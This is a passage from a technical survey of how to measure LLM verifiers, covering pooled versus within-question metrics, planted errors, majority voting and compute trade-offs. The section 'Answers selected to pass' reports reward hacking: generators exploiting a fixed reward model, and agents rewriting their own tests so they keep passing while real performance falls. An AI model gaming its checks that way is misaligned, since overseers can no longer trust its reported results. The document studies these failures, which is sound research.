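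Some of the drop from 68 to 17 per cent may have other causes. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, and verifiers may favour solutions that resemble their own. Grading errors also matter more for strong generators. If a generator is right 95 per cent of the time and the grader wrongly fails 2 per cent of its correct answers, more than a quarter of its "wrong" answers are actually right. But grading errors of this size would lower a 68 per cent rejection rate only to about 49 per cent, and nearly all the verifiers caught fewer errors from stronger generators. Iyengar found that unit tests pass more of a strong generator's wrong programs, which also suggests that stronger generators' errors are harder to catch.

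A weaker generator can therefore gain more from the same verifier. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. On 181 mathematics problems that the 15 generators solved 70 to 80 per cent of the time on average, filtering cut the larger model's lead from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Much of the lead would have disappeared even if both models' errors had been equally easy to catch, because the smaller model had more errors to remove. If the verifier from the worked example filtered two generators with a pass@1 of 0.70 and 0.80 on equally hard questions, the lead would shrink from 10 points to about 5. The 181 problems also cover only one band of difficulty. Across whole subject areas, filtering removed over 30 per cent of the lead for most pairs of models.

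The choice of questions can also hide differences between verifiers. On questions of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to answer questions. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 0.65. A test of hard problems could therefore make a strong verifier look no better than a mediocre one.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will have different error rates. But the main patterns also held for two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict. Both accepted fewer correct answers on harder questions and caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

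### Pooled and within-question averages

A verifier can look useful across a benchmark even if it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on any single question. Suppose a generator solves an easy question 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 10 per cent of the time. The verifier accepts 90 per cent of both correct and incorrect answers to the easy question, and 10 per cent of both to the hard one. The table shows the result for 100 answers to each question.

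| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 81 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hard question | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both, pooled | 82 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The pooled verification gain is 0.32, but the gain on each question is zero. The verifier doesn't help choose between answers to the same question, so a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer would be right 90 per cent of the time on the easy question and 10 per cent on the hard one, the same as without a verifier. The verifier does help a system decide whether to answer. A system that tries each question once and gives no answer if the verifier rejects its attempt would answer half the time and be right in 82 per cent of those cases, which is the pooled precision.

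Balancing the pool within each question exposes the problem. With four correct and four wrong answers to each question, this verifier accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. But a generator may not produce enough of both. When fewer than four of the 64 answers were correct, Zhou and colleagues kept all the correct ones and filled the remaining places with wrong ones. They did the reverse when fewer than four were wrong. If the generator got 63 of 64 answers right on the easy question and one of 64 on the hard one, the easy question's pool would have seven correct answers and one wrong, and the hard question's pool would have one correct and seven wrong. The verifier would then accept 80 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, and would again seem to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues limit this effect by reporting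 many results separately by difficulty, and they calculate verification gain for each question.

Lu and colleagues calculate precision from pooled rates. The correlation they found between calculated and actual gains is good evidence that their measure can rank pairings of generators and verifiers, but it does not establish that the calculated gains are the right size. If every calculated gain were twice the actual gain, the correlation would still be perfect.

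Iyengar found an error of about that size. On the science questions in GPQA, asking a judge nine times instead of once raised verified success by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64. A forecast based on pooled acceptance rates predicted increases of 3.7 and 10.0 points. The judges' acceptance rates varied with question difficulty, and pooling discarded that information. A forecast that kept each question's answers and verdicts together was accurate to within 0.2 points.

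For verifiers that give scores, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) describes two questions with ten answers each, for which the AUC is 0.9 when all the answers are pooled but 0.5 within each question. This happens, for instance, if nine answers to the easy question and one answer to the hard question are correct, and the verifier gives all the easy question's answers the same high score and all the hard question's answers the same low score. The paper proposes calculating the AUC for each question and averaging the results, leaving out questions whose answers are all right or all wrong.

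The difference between pooled and within-task AUC can be small. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Iyengar measured a pooled AUC of 0.79 and a within-task AUC of 0.75 for a language model that scored proposed fixes. The scores partly reflected difficulty, since a task's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with how often the agent solved it. But the model separated good fixes from bad ones almost as well within tasks as in the pooled data.

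Pooled measures, which compare answers across questions, can still lead a developer to choose the wrong method. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) compared ways of measuring a model's confidence in an answer, then used that confidence to weight votes among answers. The methods in which the model put its confidence into words did best on standard pooled measures but worst in the vote, which depends on comparing answers to the same question.

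### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can test a verifier on errors they have planted, on errors made by other models or on the generator's own errors. With planted errors, the researcher knows where each error is, but the errors can easily be too obvious. Davidson and colleagues note that a verifier can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London". They tested this effect with false claims that a song held a certain position on the Billboard music chart in a given week. Models from OpenAI and Google were less likely to reject the claim if the song had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The difference was largest when the song was one week out.

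*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) uses both planted and natural errors to test a system that decides whether to show or withhold a model's answers to questions about a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers marked as correct. Fixed rules caught every planted error of the four kinds they covered, and the system withheld 70 to 90 per cent of the answers with errors that only a language model judge could catch. But it withheld only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers that the model itself had produced.

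The system withheld 43.7 per cent of wrong answers, but it also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct answers in which errors were later planted. If those correct answers are typical, the system withholds wrong answers only 4 to 10 percentage points more often than correct ones. The difference would be at least 30 points if it were estimated from the planted errors that the judge checked.

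A test set that contains only errors cannot measure false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten research papers and counted only those errors, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. All the systems struggled with errors of omission, and there were seven errors that no system found. The planted errors were spread evenly over several categories, but the paper warns that real errors may be concentrated in the categories that AI reviewers handle badly.

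A planted error may not be equivalent to a natural one, even if their content is similar. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted errors in multiplication exercises. These errors covered nearly all the kinds of mistake the models made themselves, and often matched the exact mistakes, but training on the exercises did not teach the models to correct their own work. This is only indirect evidence about tests of verifiers, because the experiment measured self-correction.

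Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on whose work the error appears to be. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presents errors either as part of a model's own output or as someone else's work. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent for errors that models could correct in someone else's work but left uncorrected in their own. A test that presents a model's mistakes as someone else's may therefore overstate how well the model would catch them while working. If a model rechecks its work as it writes, the natural errors in its finished answers also exclude the mistakes it noticed and removed.

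Errors from other models occur naturally, and a shared pool of them allows a fair comparison between verifiers. But Qwen2.5-72B's results on mathematics show that a verifier's performance on these errors poorly predicts its performance with a different generator. To estimate the verification gain for a particular system, a developer needs answers from that system's generator, in the proportions it produces them.

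### Answers selected to pass

Even testing a verifier on the generator's own answers becomes misleading once someone uses the verifier to select answers or train the generator. Suppose a generator is right 40 per cent of the time, and a verifier accepts 80 per cent of its correct answers and 1 per cent of its wrong ones. The verifier's precision is 0.98. The few wrong answers that pass all use the same trick, which always fools the verifier. Training that rewards acceptance then teaches the generator to use the trick in half of its answers, while 40 per cent remain correct. The same verifier now accepts over 80 per cent of the wrong answers, and its precision falls to 0.39.

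Choosing among many samples produces a milder version of this effect. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 programs for each task in the MBPP programming benchmark, and the same model rated them without running them. With two candidates, its top-rated program scored on average 84 per cent as high as one chosen using the real unit tests. With 32 candidates, this fell to 73 per cent. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the programs, the figure fell from 86 to 82 per cent, which could be due to chance.

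For each task, the researchers also identified the most overrated of 32 ordinary programs. On average, the weaker judge scored that program 0.53 higher than the tests did, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, since finding the program required the real test results. But none of these programs was written to deceive, so ordinary variation among samples is enough to produce wrong programs that a judge rates highly. When the researchers instructed a model to write subtly wrong code, it mostly wrote correct code, so that experiment provides little evidence about deliberate deception.

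Training puts more pressure on a verifier than sampling does. In another experiment from the same paper, reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model raised the reward model's scores while the score on real tests fell by 90 per cent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can find and repeat its errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong answers that reliably pass can stall it or make performance collapse. Because the errors change as the generator improves, the survey recommends testing verifiers on the outputs of the model in training. It also concludes that a verifier's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how robust it will be.

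An AI agent that writes its own tests can change the verifier along with the answers. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this with five Atari video games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Over ten rounds, an agent revised both a game-playing program and the tests that judged it. The researchers then scored the program in games that the agent could not see, which included changes such as actions that sometimes repeated.

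Seven models each worked on all five games. In all 35 cases, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 programs played worse than random moves. In one run of Breakout, in which a player breaks bricks with a bouncing ball, the program's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100 per cent. Part of the discrepancy comes from hidden changes to the games, which the agent could not have known about, but those changes do not explain why the tests kept passing when the real score fell by more than half.

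Guo and colleagues prove a general limit on such tests. Suppose a system must decide whether to accept an update, using only evidence that the agent can see. For any rule it uses,

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that a good update and a harmful one give to any observable result. In the terms used for verifiers, r − f cannot exceed TV. If the agent's tests almost always pass whether or not an update is harmful, and nothing else distinguishes the two, TV is close to zero and no acceptance rule can work well. The limit applies equally to outside tests, which help only if their results differ between good and harmful updates.

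Stricter self-written tests did not solve the problem in Breakout. Four of the six models had lower real scores when the agent could only strengthen its tests, or when each program had to beat a trivial one, than with no protection. After the researchers added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one and rejected those that were clearly worse, average real scores rose for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0, though results varied widely between runs.

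The audit may account for less of the improvement than this suggests. In a smaller comparison with four models and equal numbers of proposed updates, the average real score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the audit. A system that used the agent's own tests to decide whether to keep the previous program reached 13.9. Most of the improvement here came from being able to reject an update and keep the old version rather than from the outside evidence.

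The audit is also a verifier, and it makes errors. In one run, it accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The agent normally learned only whether the audit had accepted its update. When the agent also saw the audit scores, average real performance was lower for five of the six models and no better for the sixth.

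## Majority voting as the baseline

Verification gain uses pass@1, the accuracy of a single sample, as its baseline. But a system that draws several samples can often beat pass@1 through majority voting, also called self-consistency, which returns the most common answer without judging any of the samples.

The generator writes N solutions to the same question. A program extracts the final answer from each one and groups equivalent answers, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. It then returns the answer with the largest group, choosing at random in a tie. The winner needs more votes than any other answer, but it doesn't need more than half. If ten runs on Jeff's problem give 80 six times, 400 three times and 100 once, the vote returns 80.

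Majority voting uses the same samples as a verifier and needs no judge, which makes it a fairer baseline than pass@1. If a verifier raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.64 and a vote over the same samples reaches 0.71, the developer would do better to use the vote instead of the verifier.

### Two cases with the same pass@1

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time. In the scattered case, six wrong answers each have a probability of 0.10. In the shared case, one wrong answer has a probability of 0.45, and the remaining 0.15 is spread over answers that never repeat. The table compares majority voting with the verifier from the worked example, which has a precision of 0.64. The system returns the first answer this verifier accepts, and fails if it accepts none.

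| Samples | Vote, scattered errors | Vote, shared error | Verifier, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Majority voting does no better with two samples than with one, because ties are broken at random. When errors are scattered, the correct answer is four times as common as any wrong one, so voting converges on it and is ahead of the verifier by the time there are eight samples. Voting converges on the wrong answer if the samples share an error, and the verifier then does better at every sample size in the table.

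In the shared case, majority voting with four or eight samples does slightly better than pass@1, because it tends to discard answers that never repeat. Further samples eventually make the result much worse. A study that stopped at eight samples would report a small gain from voting on such a question and miss the later decline.

The last column assumes that the verifier accepts every wrong answer equally often, which overstates its precision if it accepts the most common wrong answer more often than the others. If it accepted that answer 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, its precision in the shared case would fall to 0.50.

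On a benchmark, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the generator's most common answer is correct as the number of samples grows. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that this limit depends only on how the generator distributes its answers.

### Is a vote a verifier?

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) define a verifier as any function that picks one answer from several samples, which includes majority voting. They call the generation-verification gap positive if the picked answer is correct more often than an average sample, which is the same as a positive verification gain. With majority voting, they report a positive gap on three test sets.

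Researchers disagree about whether majority voting counts as verification. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treats agreement among different models as a verifier and compares it with a model that scores each candidate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list voting among the baselines that do no verification. Voting fits a broad definition of a verifier because it scores each answer by how often it occurs, without seeing the answer key.

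But voting never examines a solution. A positive gap from voting shows that the correct answer is the most common one often enough to beat an average sample, not that the model can recognise a correct answer when shown one. In the scattered case above, voting over eight samples gains 0.31 even if the same model judges answers no better than chance. Voting among a model's own samples also cannot find the flaw in a single piece of work from another system, which a human or AI supervisor often has to do.

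The gain from voting can still be useful for training. Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own 32 samples. With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems roughly matched that of a model trained with the answer key. With the third, which contained about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem.

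At that point the samples agree almost perfectly, so the reward is near its maximum, while the gap between the vote and the average sample is close to zero. Computing the majority answers once, from the original model, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. These fixed answers also contained errors, but they could no longer change as the model's samples came to agree.

### Rising coverage and a flat vote

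In Iyengar's analysis of competition mathematics problems, majority voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stayed near 43 per cent accuracy while coverage reached 98 per cent. Pass@1 was 27 per cent, so voting gained about 16 points without a verifier. A verifier that reached 40 per cent would beat pass@1 by 13 points but still do worse than majority voting.

The samples come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew 10,000 for each problem. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The researchers tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest reward-model score, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent accuracy. The extra coverage came from correct answers that the model gives too rarely to change which answer is most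 common.

Some rare correct answers may be lucky guesses, and a verifier would have no sound basis for selecting them. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to school arithmetic problems, and found that the reasoning was correct in over 90 per cent of them. On problems that the model solved at most 10 per cent of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem with a faulty answer key. A verifier that checks the reasoning could therefore, in principle, find correct answers that a majority vote misses. But the sample is small, and the competition problems are harder than these arithmetic problems.

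Using several models does not necessarily prevent shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, but this is a demanding comparison because the vote includes weaker models and identifying the best model requires the answer key.

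### Weaver against the vote

Weaver, the weighted combination of 33 verifiers described earlier, did much better than voting. The table gives average accuracy on the four benchmarks that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used, with 100 samples per question. In self-verification, a model checks its own solutions, while multi-agent verification combines several prompted judges.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gain over pass@1 (68.4%) | Gain over the vote |
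|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2 | +3.8 | 0 |
| Single highly ranked reward model | 72.7 | +4.3 | +0.5 |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 69.1 | +0.7 | −3.1 |
| Self-verification | 66.9 | −1.5 | −5.3 |
| Multi-agent verification | 71.6 | +3.2 | −0.6 |
| Weaver | 87.7 | +19.3 | +15.5 |

Multi-agent verification and the equally weighted ensemble both improve on pass@1 but do worse than majority voting. The ensemble outperforms majority voting on only one of the four benchmarks, a set of college-level questions. Averaging fails because the verifiers differ widely in accuracy and the poor ones count as much as the good ones.

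Weaver's advantage over majority voting depends partly on a few labelled questions, which it uses to set the cut-off score above which each verifier counts as accepting an answer. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, its average was 79.0 per cent, still 6.8 points above majority voting.

The result for graduate-level science questions is less secure. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1 per cent for Weaver and 47.4 per cent for majority voting. However, Iyengar got only about 43 per cent on such questions when selecting by the published Weaver scores, no better than pass@1. Iyengar used at most 64 samples per question, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Iyengar's best result on competition mathematics was in line with the original. Without the science questions, Weaver's average lead over majority voting is 12.3 points, so the main conclusion does not depend on them.

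### Debate and self-correction

Several apparent successes of self-correction came from sampling multiple answers. In multi-agent debate, copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) compared debate among copies of ChatGPT with majority voting. Debate among three copies did slightly better than a vote over three answers. But each copy produces several answers during a debate, and a vote over the same total number of answers did significantly better than debate. The paper therefore attributes debate's improvement to choosing among multiple answers. This comparison did not test a single model revising its own work.

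*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) later tested Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length, in its reasoning mode. It changed its answers in only 2 to 6 per cent of cases, compared with 42 to 90 per cent for models of similar size without such training. In one test, debate reached 90 per cent accuracy and a single copy reached 85 per cent, but debate used 14.6 times as many tokens. That many tokens would be enough for a vote among 14 independent answers. Unless debate beats that vote, the five-point gain may not come from the copies' criticism of one another.

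Debate also lost some correct answers. The share of questions on which at least one copy was right fell from 93 to 91 per cent during debate, but rose from 93 to 94 per cent when each copy revised its answer alone. In another test, revising alone left accuracy unchanged at 73.6 per cent.

### Equal samples and equal compute

Giving the vote and the verifier the same number of solutions still favours the verifier if checking is expensive. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting with a generative verifier, a language model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. If a system draws S solutions and checks each one V times, its cost is

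C = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution, and the cost of one solution is 1. In their main experiment λ was 2, so a solution with 32 checks cost 65 units. Comparing eight solutions on each side would give the verifier a budget of 520 units and the vote a budget of 8.

Whether a verifier was more efficient than majority voting depended on whether the comparison included the computation used for checking. Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a version of the same model with extra training checked them. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the accuracy of majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. When the checks were included, the verifier needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8 per cent.

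A larger Llama model and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern. QwQ-32B needed four times as much computation to match majority voting and 16 times as much to improve on it by 2.5 per cent. On science questions, the larger Llama model needed 256 times as much computation for a 2.5 per cent improvement. That experiment used only 64 questions, so the improvement amounts to one or two questions and could easily be due to chance.

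Despite these multiples, verification can be a better use of computation than more votes. In the main experiment, the vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so voting alone could not have produced the extra 3.8 per cent, however many solutions were generated. Verification also helped most on hard problems, where it improved on the vote by up to 30 per cent in relative terms. It therefore makes sense to generate more solutions until the vote levels off, and then to consider adding verification.

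For systems that use a verifier, Singhi and colleagues estimate that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, a system should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as many times. Iyengar adapted this rule to a set of language model judges. The adapted rule came within 0.05 points of the best allocation on mathematics but fell 1.2 points short on science questions, where extra checks were more useful.

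Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to give each solution a single score without writing any reasoning. Scoring 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model added only 2 per cent to the compute used to generate them, less than generating one more solution would have added. Comparing this verifier with a majority vote over the same 32 solutions is therefore almost a comparison at equal compute. By contrast, a generative verifier that checked each solution once used over 50 per cent more compute than generating the solutions did.

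### Votes weighted by a verifier

On its own, the low-compute verifier was less accurate than voting, at least in mathematics, but combining the two improved on voting alone in Montgomery and colleagues' tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 32 solutions per problem. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Other mathematics | Science |
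|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest verifier score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

On AIME 2025, choosing the highest-scoring response does 8.9 points better than pass@1 but 5.8 points worse than the plain majority vote. The weighted vote beats the plain vote by 2.2 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so that gain is less than one problem on average. But the weighted vote beat the plain vote on all four benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

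The shared case shows why the combination works. The correct answer has a probability of 0.40 and the verifier accepts it 80 per cent of the time, so it is both sampled and accepted with probability 0.32. For the popular wrong answer, with a probability of 0.45 and an acceptance rate of 30 per cent, the figure is 0.135. A vote among accepted answers therefore converges on the correct one, whereas the plain vote converges on the wrong one and the verifier alone never exceeds an accuracy of 0.64. The method would fail if the verifier accepted the popular wrong answer more than 71 per cent of the time.

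According to *Inference Scaling Laws*, the weighted vote has a higher limit than the plain vote as long as the verifier gives correct solutions higher scores on average. This informal version of its theorem is too strong. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 and one wrong answer has 0.38. Suppose also that the verifier accepts the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, that wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, and no others. It accepts only 57 per cent of wrong answers overall, so it is better than random, yet the plain vote converges on the correct answer and the weighted vote on the wrong one. The outcome depends on how the verifier scores the most common wrong answers. Weighted voting was consistently better in the paper's experiments, but in Brown and colleagues' work both the weighted and plain votes levelled off at about 100 samples.

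Another way to combine the two signals is to average the scores for each final answer and subtract a penalty if few solutions support it. Montgomery and colleagues use a penalty of 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1), where N is the total number of solutions and n is the number that share the answer. With 32 solutions, an answer that appears once with a score of 0.95 gets 0.08 after the penalty, while one that appears ten times with an average score of 0.60 gets 0.44. The penalty guards against choosing a wrong answer because the verifier scored a single solution too highly. The method scored 69.1 per cent on AIME 2025 and did better than a generative verifier for any compute budget below roughly that needed to write 35 solutions.

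### Answers that cannot be counted

Majority voting only helps if different samples can give the same answer. Two correct proofs of a theorem rarely have the same wording, and two correct programs may share few lines. If every sample is different, each gets one vote and the tie is broken at random, so the expected accuracy equals pass@1. For proofs and long programs, pass@1 is therefore usually the right baseline for a system without a verifier.

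In these domains, readers can easily mistake coverage for verified success. When Brown and colleagues increased DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's attempts at each of a set of real software issues from one to 250, the share solved rose from 15.9 to 56 per cent. An issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests, which also defined correctness. The 56 per cent is therefore pass@250, and a developer who did not yet have those tests would need another way to find the right attempt. Formal proofs avoid this problem because the proof checker is available when the system chooses its answer.

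For software, a language model can score the attempts, as in Iyengar's experiment described earlier. Averaged over budgets of one to 16 attempts, choosing an attempt at random solved 3.6 points fewer issues than using the score threshold that was best in hindsight. Thresholds chosen on other issues made up most of that difference.

A system can sometimes take a majority vote over programs by running all the candidates on the same inputs, grouping those that produce the same outputs, and returning a program from the largest group. This makes voting a usable baseline for short, self-contained programs. Like other majority votes, it can still select a wrong program if most candidates misread the task in the same way, because their outputs will agree.

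## The same model or a different one as verifier

When a large model filters a small model's answers, accuracy may rise because checking answers is easier than producing them, or because the large model knows answers that the small one doesn't. Experiments that pair a generator with a verifier often don't separate these two explanations.

### The verifier's own solve rate

The basic control is to give the verifier the same questions and measure how often it answers them correctly. In the worked example, filtering raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.64. If the verifier is a second model with an accuracy of 0.70 on those questions by itself, the developer would do better to ask that model directly.

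Precision above the verifier's own solve rate does not prove skill at checking. Suppose the second model solves the question itself, without reading the candidate's reasoning, and accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. It is right 70 per cent of the time, and its answer matches a given wrong candidate 5 per cent of the time. Its true positive rate r is then 0.70, its false positive rate f is 0.05, and its precision is 0.90. That precision is higher than either model's solve rate, even though the second model only solved the question. Real models would do less well, because they tend to fail on the same questions. A stricter control is therefore to run this matching procedure as well, and to credit the verifier only with its improvement over matching.

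The same control applies when a model checks itself. Suppose the generator in the worked example solves each question again and accepts matching answers. Precision is 0.73 if its wrong answers are spread evenly over six values, but only 0.44 if it gives one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. A positive verification gain from self-checking may therefore be little more than the effect of a majority vote over a few answers.

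Some judges behave as if they were matching answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's own answers to grade other models. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. This happened because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underestimated models more accurate than itself. Chance agreement cannot explain much of this, since over 80 per cent of the questions had ten options.

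The control changes how to interpret a result in *LLMs as a Jury*. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate answers to each of 30 competition problems from AIME 2024. Choosing the candidate that a single model scored highest gave 30.0 per cent accuracy, and a majority vote gave 36.7 per cent. A panel of four models, including Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then solved the problems independently. Choosing the candidate that matched the panel's most common answer gave 56.7 per cent, the highest accuracy possible, because the other problems had no correct candidate. But the panel's most common answer was right on 70.0 per cent of the problems, so using that answer directly would have been more accurate than choosing a candidate. The experiment is good evidence that several models together can solve more problems than one model can, but it does not test whether any of them can verify a candidate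 answer.

A second model helps most when it is much more accurate than the generator. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) paired OLMo-7B, which answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, with three models of similar size that answered 59 to 67 per cent correctly. A signal based on the second model's uncertainty separated OLMo's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty. When Qwen-7B, at 59 per cent, was the generator and the second model was only 7 or 8 points more accurate, the same signal scored 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.82 for Qwen's own uncertainty.

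### Self-checking and model size

Song and colleagues measured self-checking in 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models are trained to predict text, with no further training in following instructions or reasoning at length. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. A single verdict can be noisy, but in a smaller test with 64 verdicts per answer, the larger models usually gave the same verdict.

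Relative gain rose with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that every tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points that differs by model family. They also report that the smallest models gain nothing, but their figures for school arithmetic clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which failed to improve under six of eight filtering methods. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points when it kept the 20% of its answers that it rated most likely to be correct, but at most 0.7 when it wrote out its reasoning before judging.

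Because relative gain rises with pass@1 even when the verifier's error rates stay fixed, better generators could produce some of this trend. Rearranging the formula for relative gain removes that effect. If g is the relative gain and p is pass@1, then

r / f = 1 + g / (p(1 − g))

The next table applies this to the school arithmetic results in which models rated their own solutions from 1 to 10 and kept those that got 8 or higher.

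| Model | pass@1 (%) | Relative gain (%) | Implied r/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −0.1 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8 | 3.1 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2 | 6.9 | 1.15 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 5.5 | 1.11 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | 8.0 | 1.14 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3 | 8.4 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 15.0 | 1.24 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8 | 10.0 | 1.23 |
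| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4 | 13.7 | 1.21 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 14.3 | 1.20 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 0.4 | 1.03 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 12.2 | 1.29 |

Between Qwen-2 1.5B and Qwen-2 72B, the relative gain rises from 10.0 to 14.3 per cent while r/f stays at about 1.2, so the whole increase could follow arithmetically from better generation. The same is true of Qwen-1.5 between 4B and 32B. Better generation does not explain the jump at Qwen-1.5 72B or the rise in the Llama-2 family, which reflect verdicts that separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

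These ratios are rough because the formula assumes that all questions are equally hard. Calculating them from the absolute gains gives 1.12, 1.12 and 1.16 for the three larger Qwen-2 models, so a small improvement is possible. A constant ratio also doesn't necessarily mean constant skill, because if a larger model's mistakes are subtler, it has to be a better verifier to keep r/f the same.

To settle this, researchers would have to publish r and f as separate values for each model and question, both on the model's own answers and on a set from a single generator that every model verifies. If r/f rose with model size on the shared set but not on the models' own answers, that would mean larger models are better verifiers but their own errors are harder to catch.

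The trend is less regular after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Song and colleagues found no steady rise in relative gain among the Qwen-1.5 chat models or the Qwen-2.5 instruct models. The Llama-2 chat models did show one, but there were only three. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a model's check on its own answer could predict correctness much better than the average probability of the answer's tokens, notably for Qwen-7B. However, the benefit was unstable on some questions, and model size alone did not explain it.

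### Changing one model at a time

Song and colleagues also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gain rose with the size of the verifier when the generator was fixed, and fell as the generator grew when the verifier was fixed.

The gains from a larger verifier could come from better checking or from greater knowledge. Llama-2 70B solves 48 per cent of the school arithmetic problems and Llama-2 7B solves 12 per cent, so the larger model could filter the smaller one's answers well just by solving the problems itself.

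Song and colleagues found that the gain fell as the generator grew, which means that verifiers separated the larger models' right and wrong answers less well. If a verifier's error rates did not depend on the generator, its gain would be largest at a pass@1 a little below one half. All three Llama-2 models are below or near that point, so the gain would have risen with generator size, from 2.9 points for the 7B model to 6.4 for the 70B model with r/f fixed at 1.29. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that verifiers miss more of a strong generator's errors.

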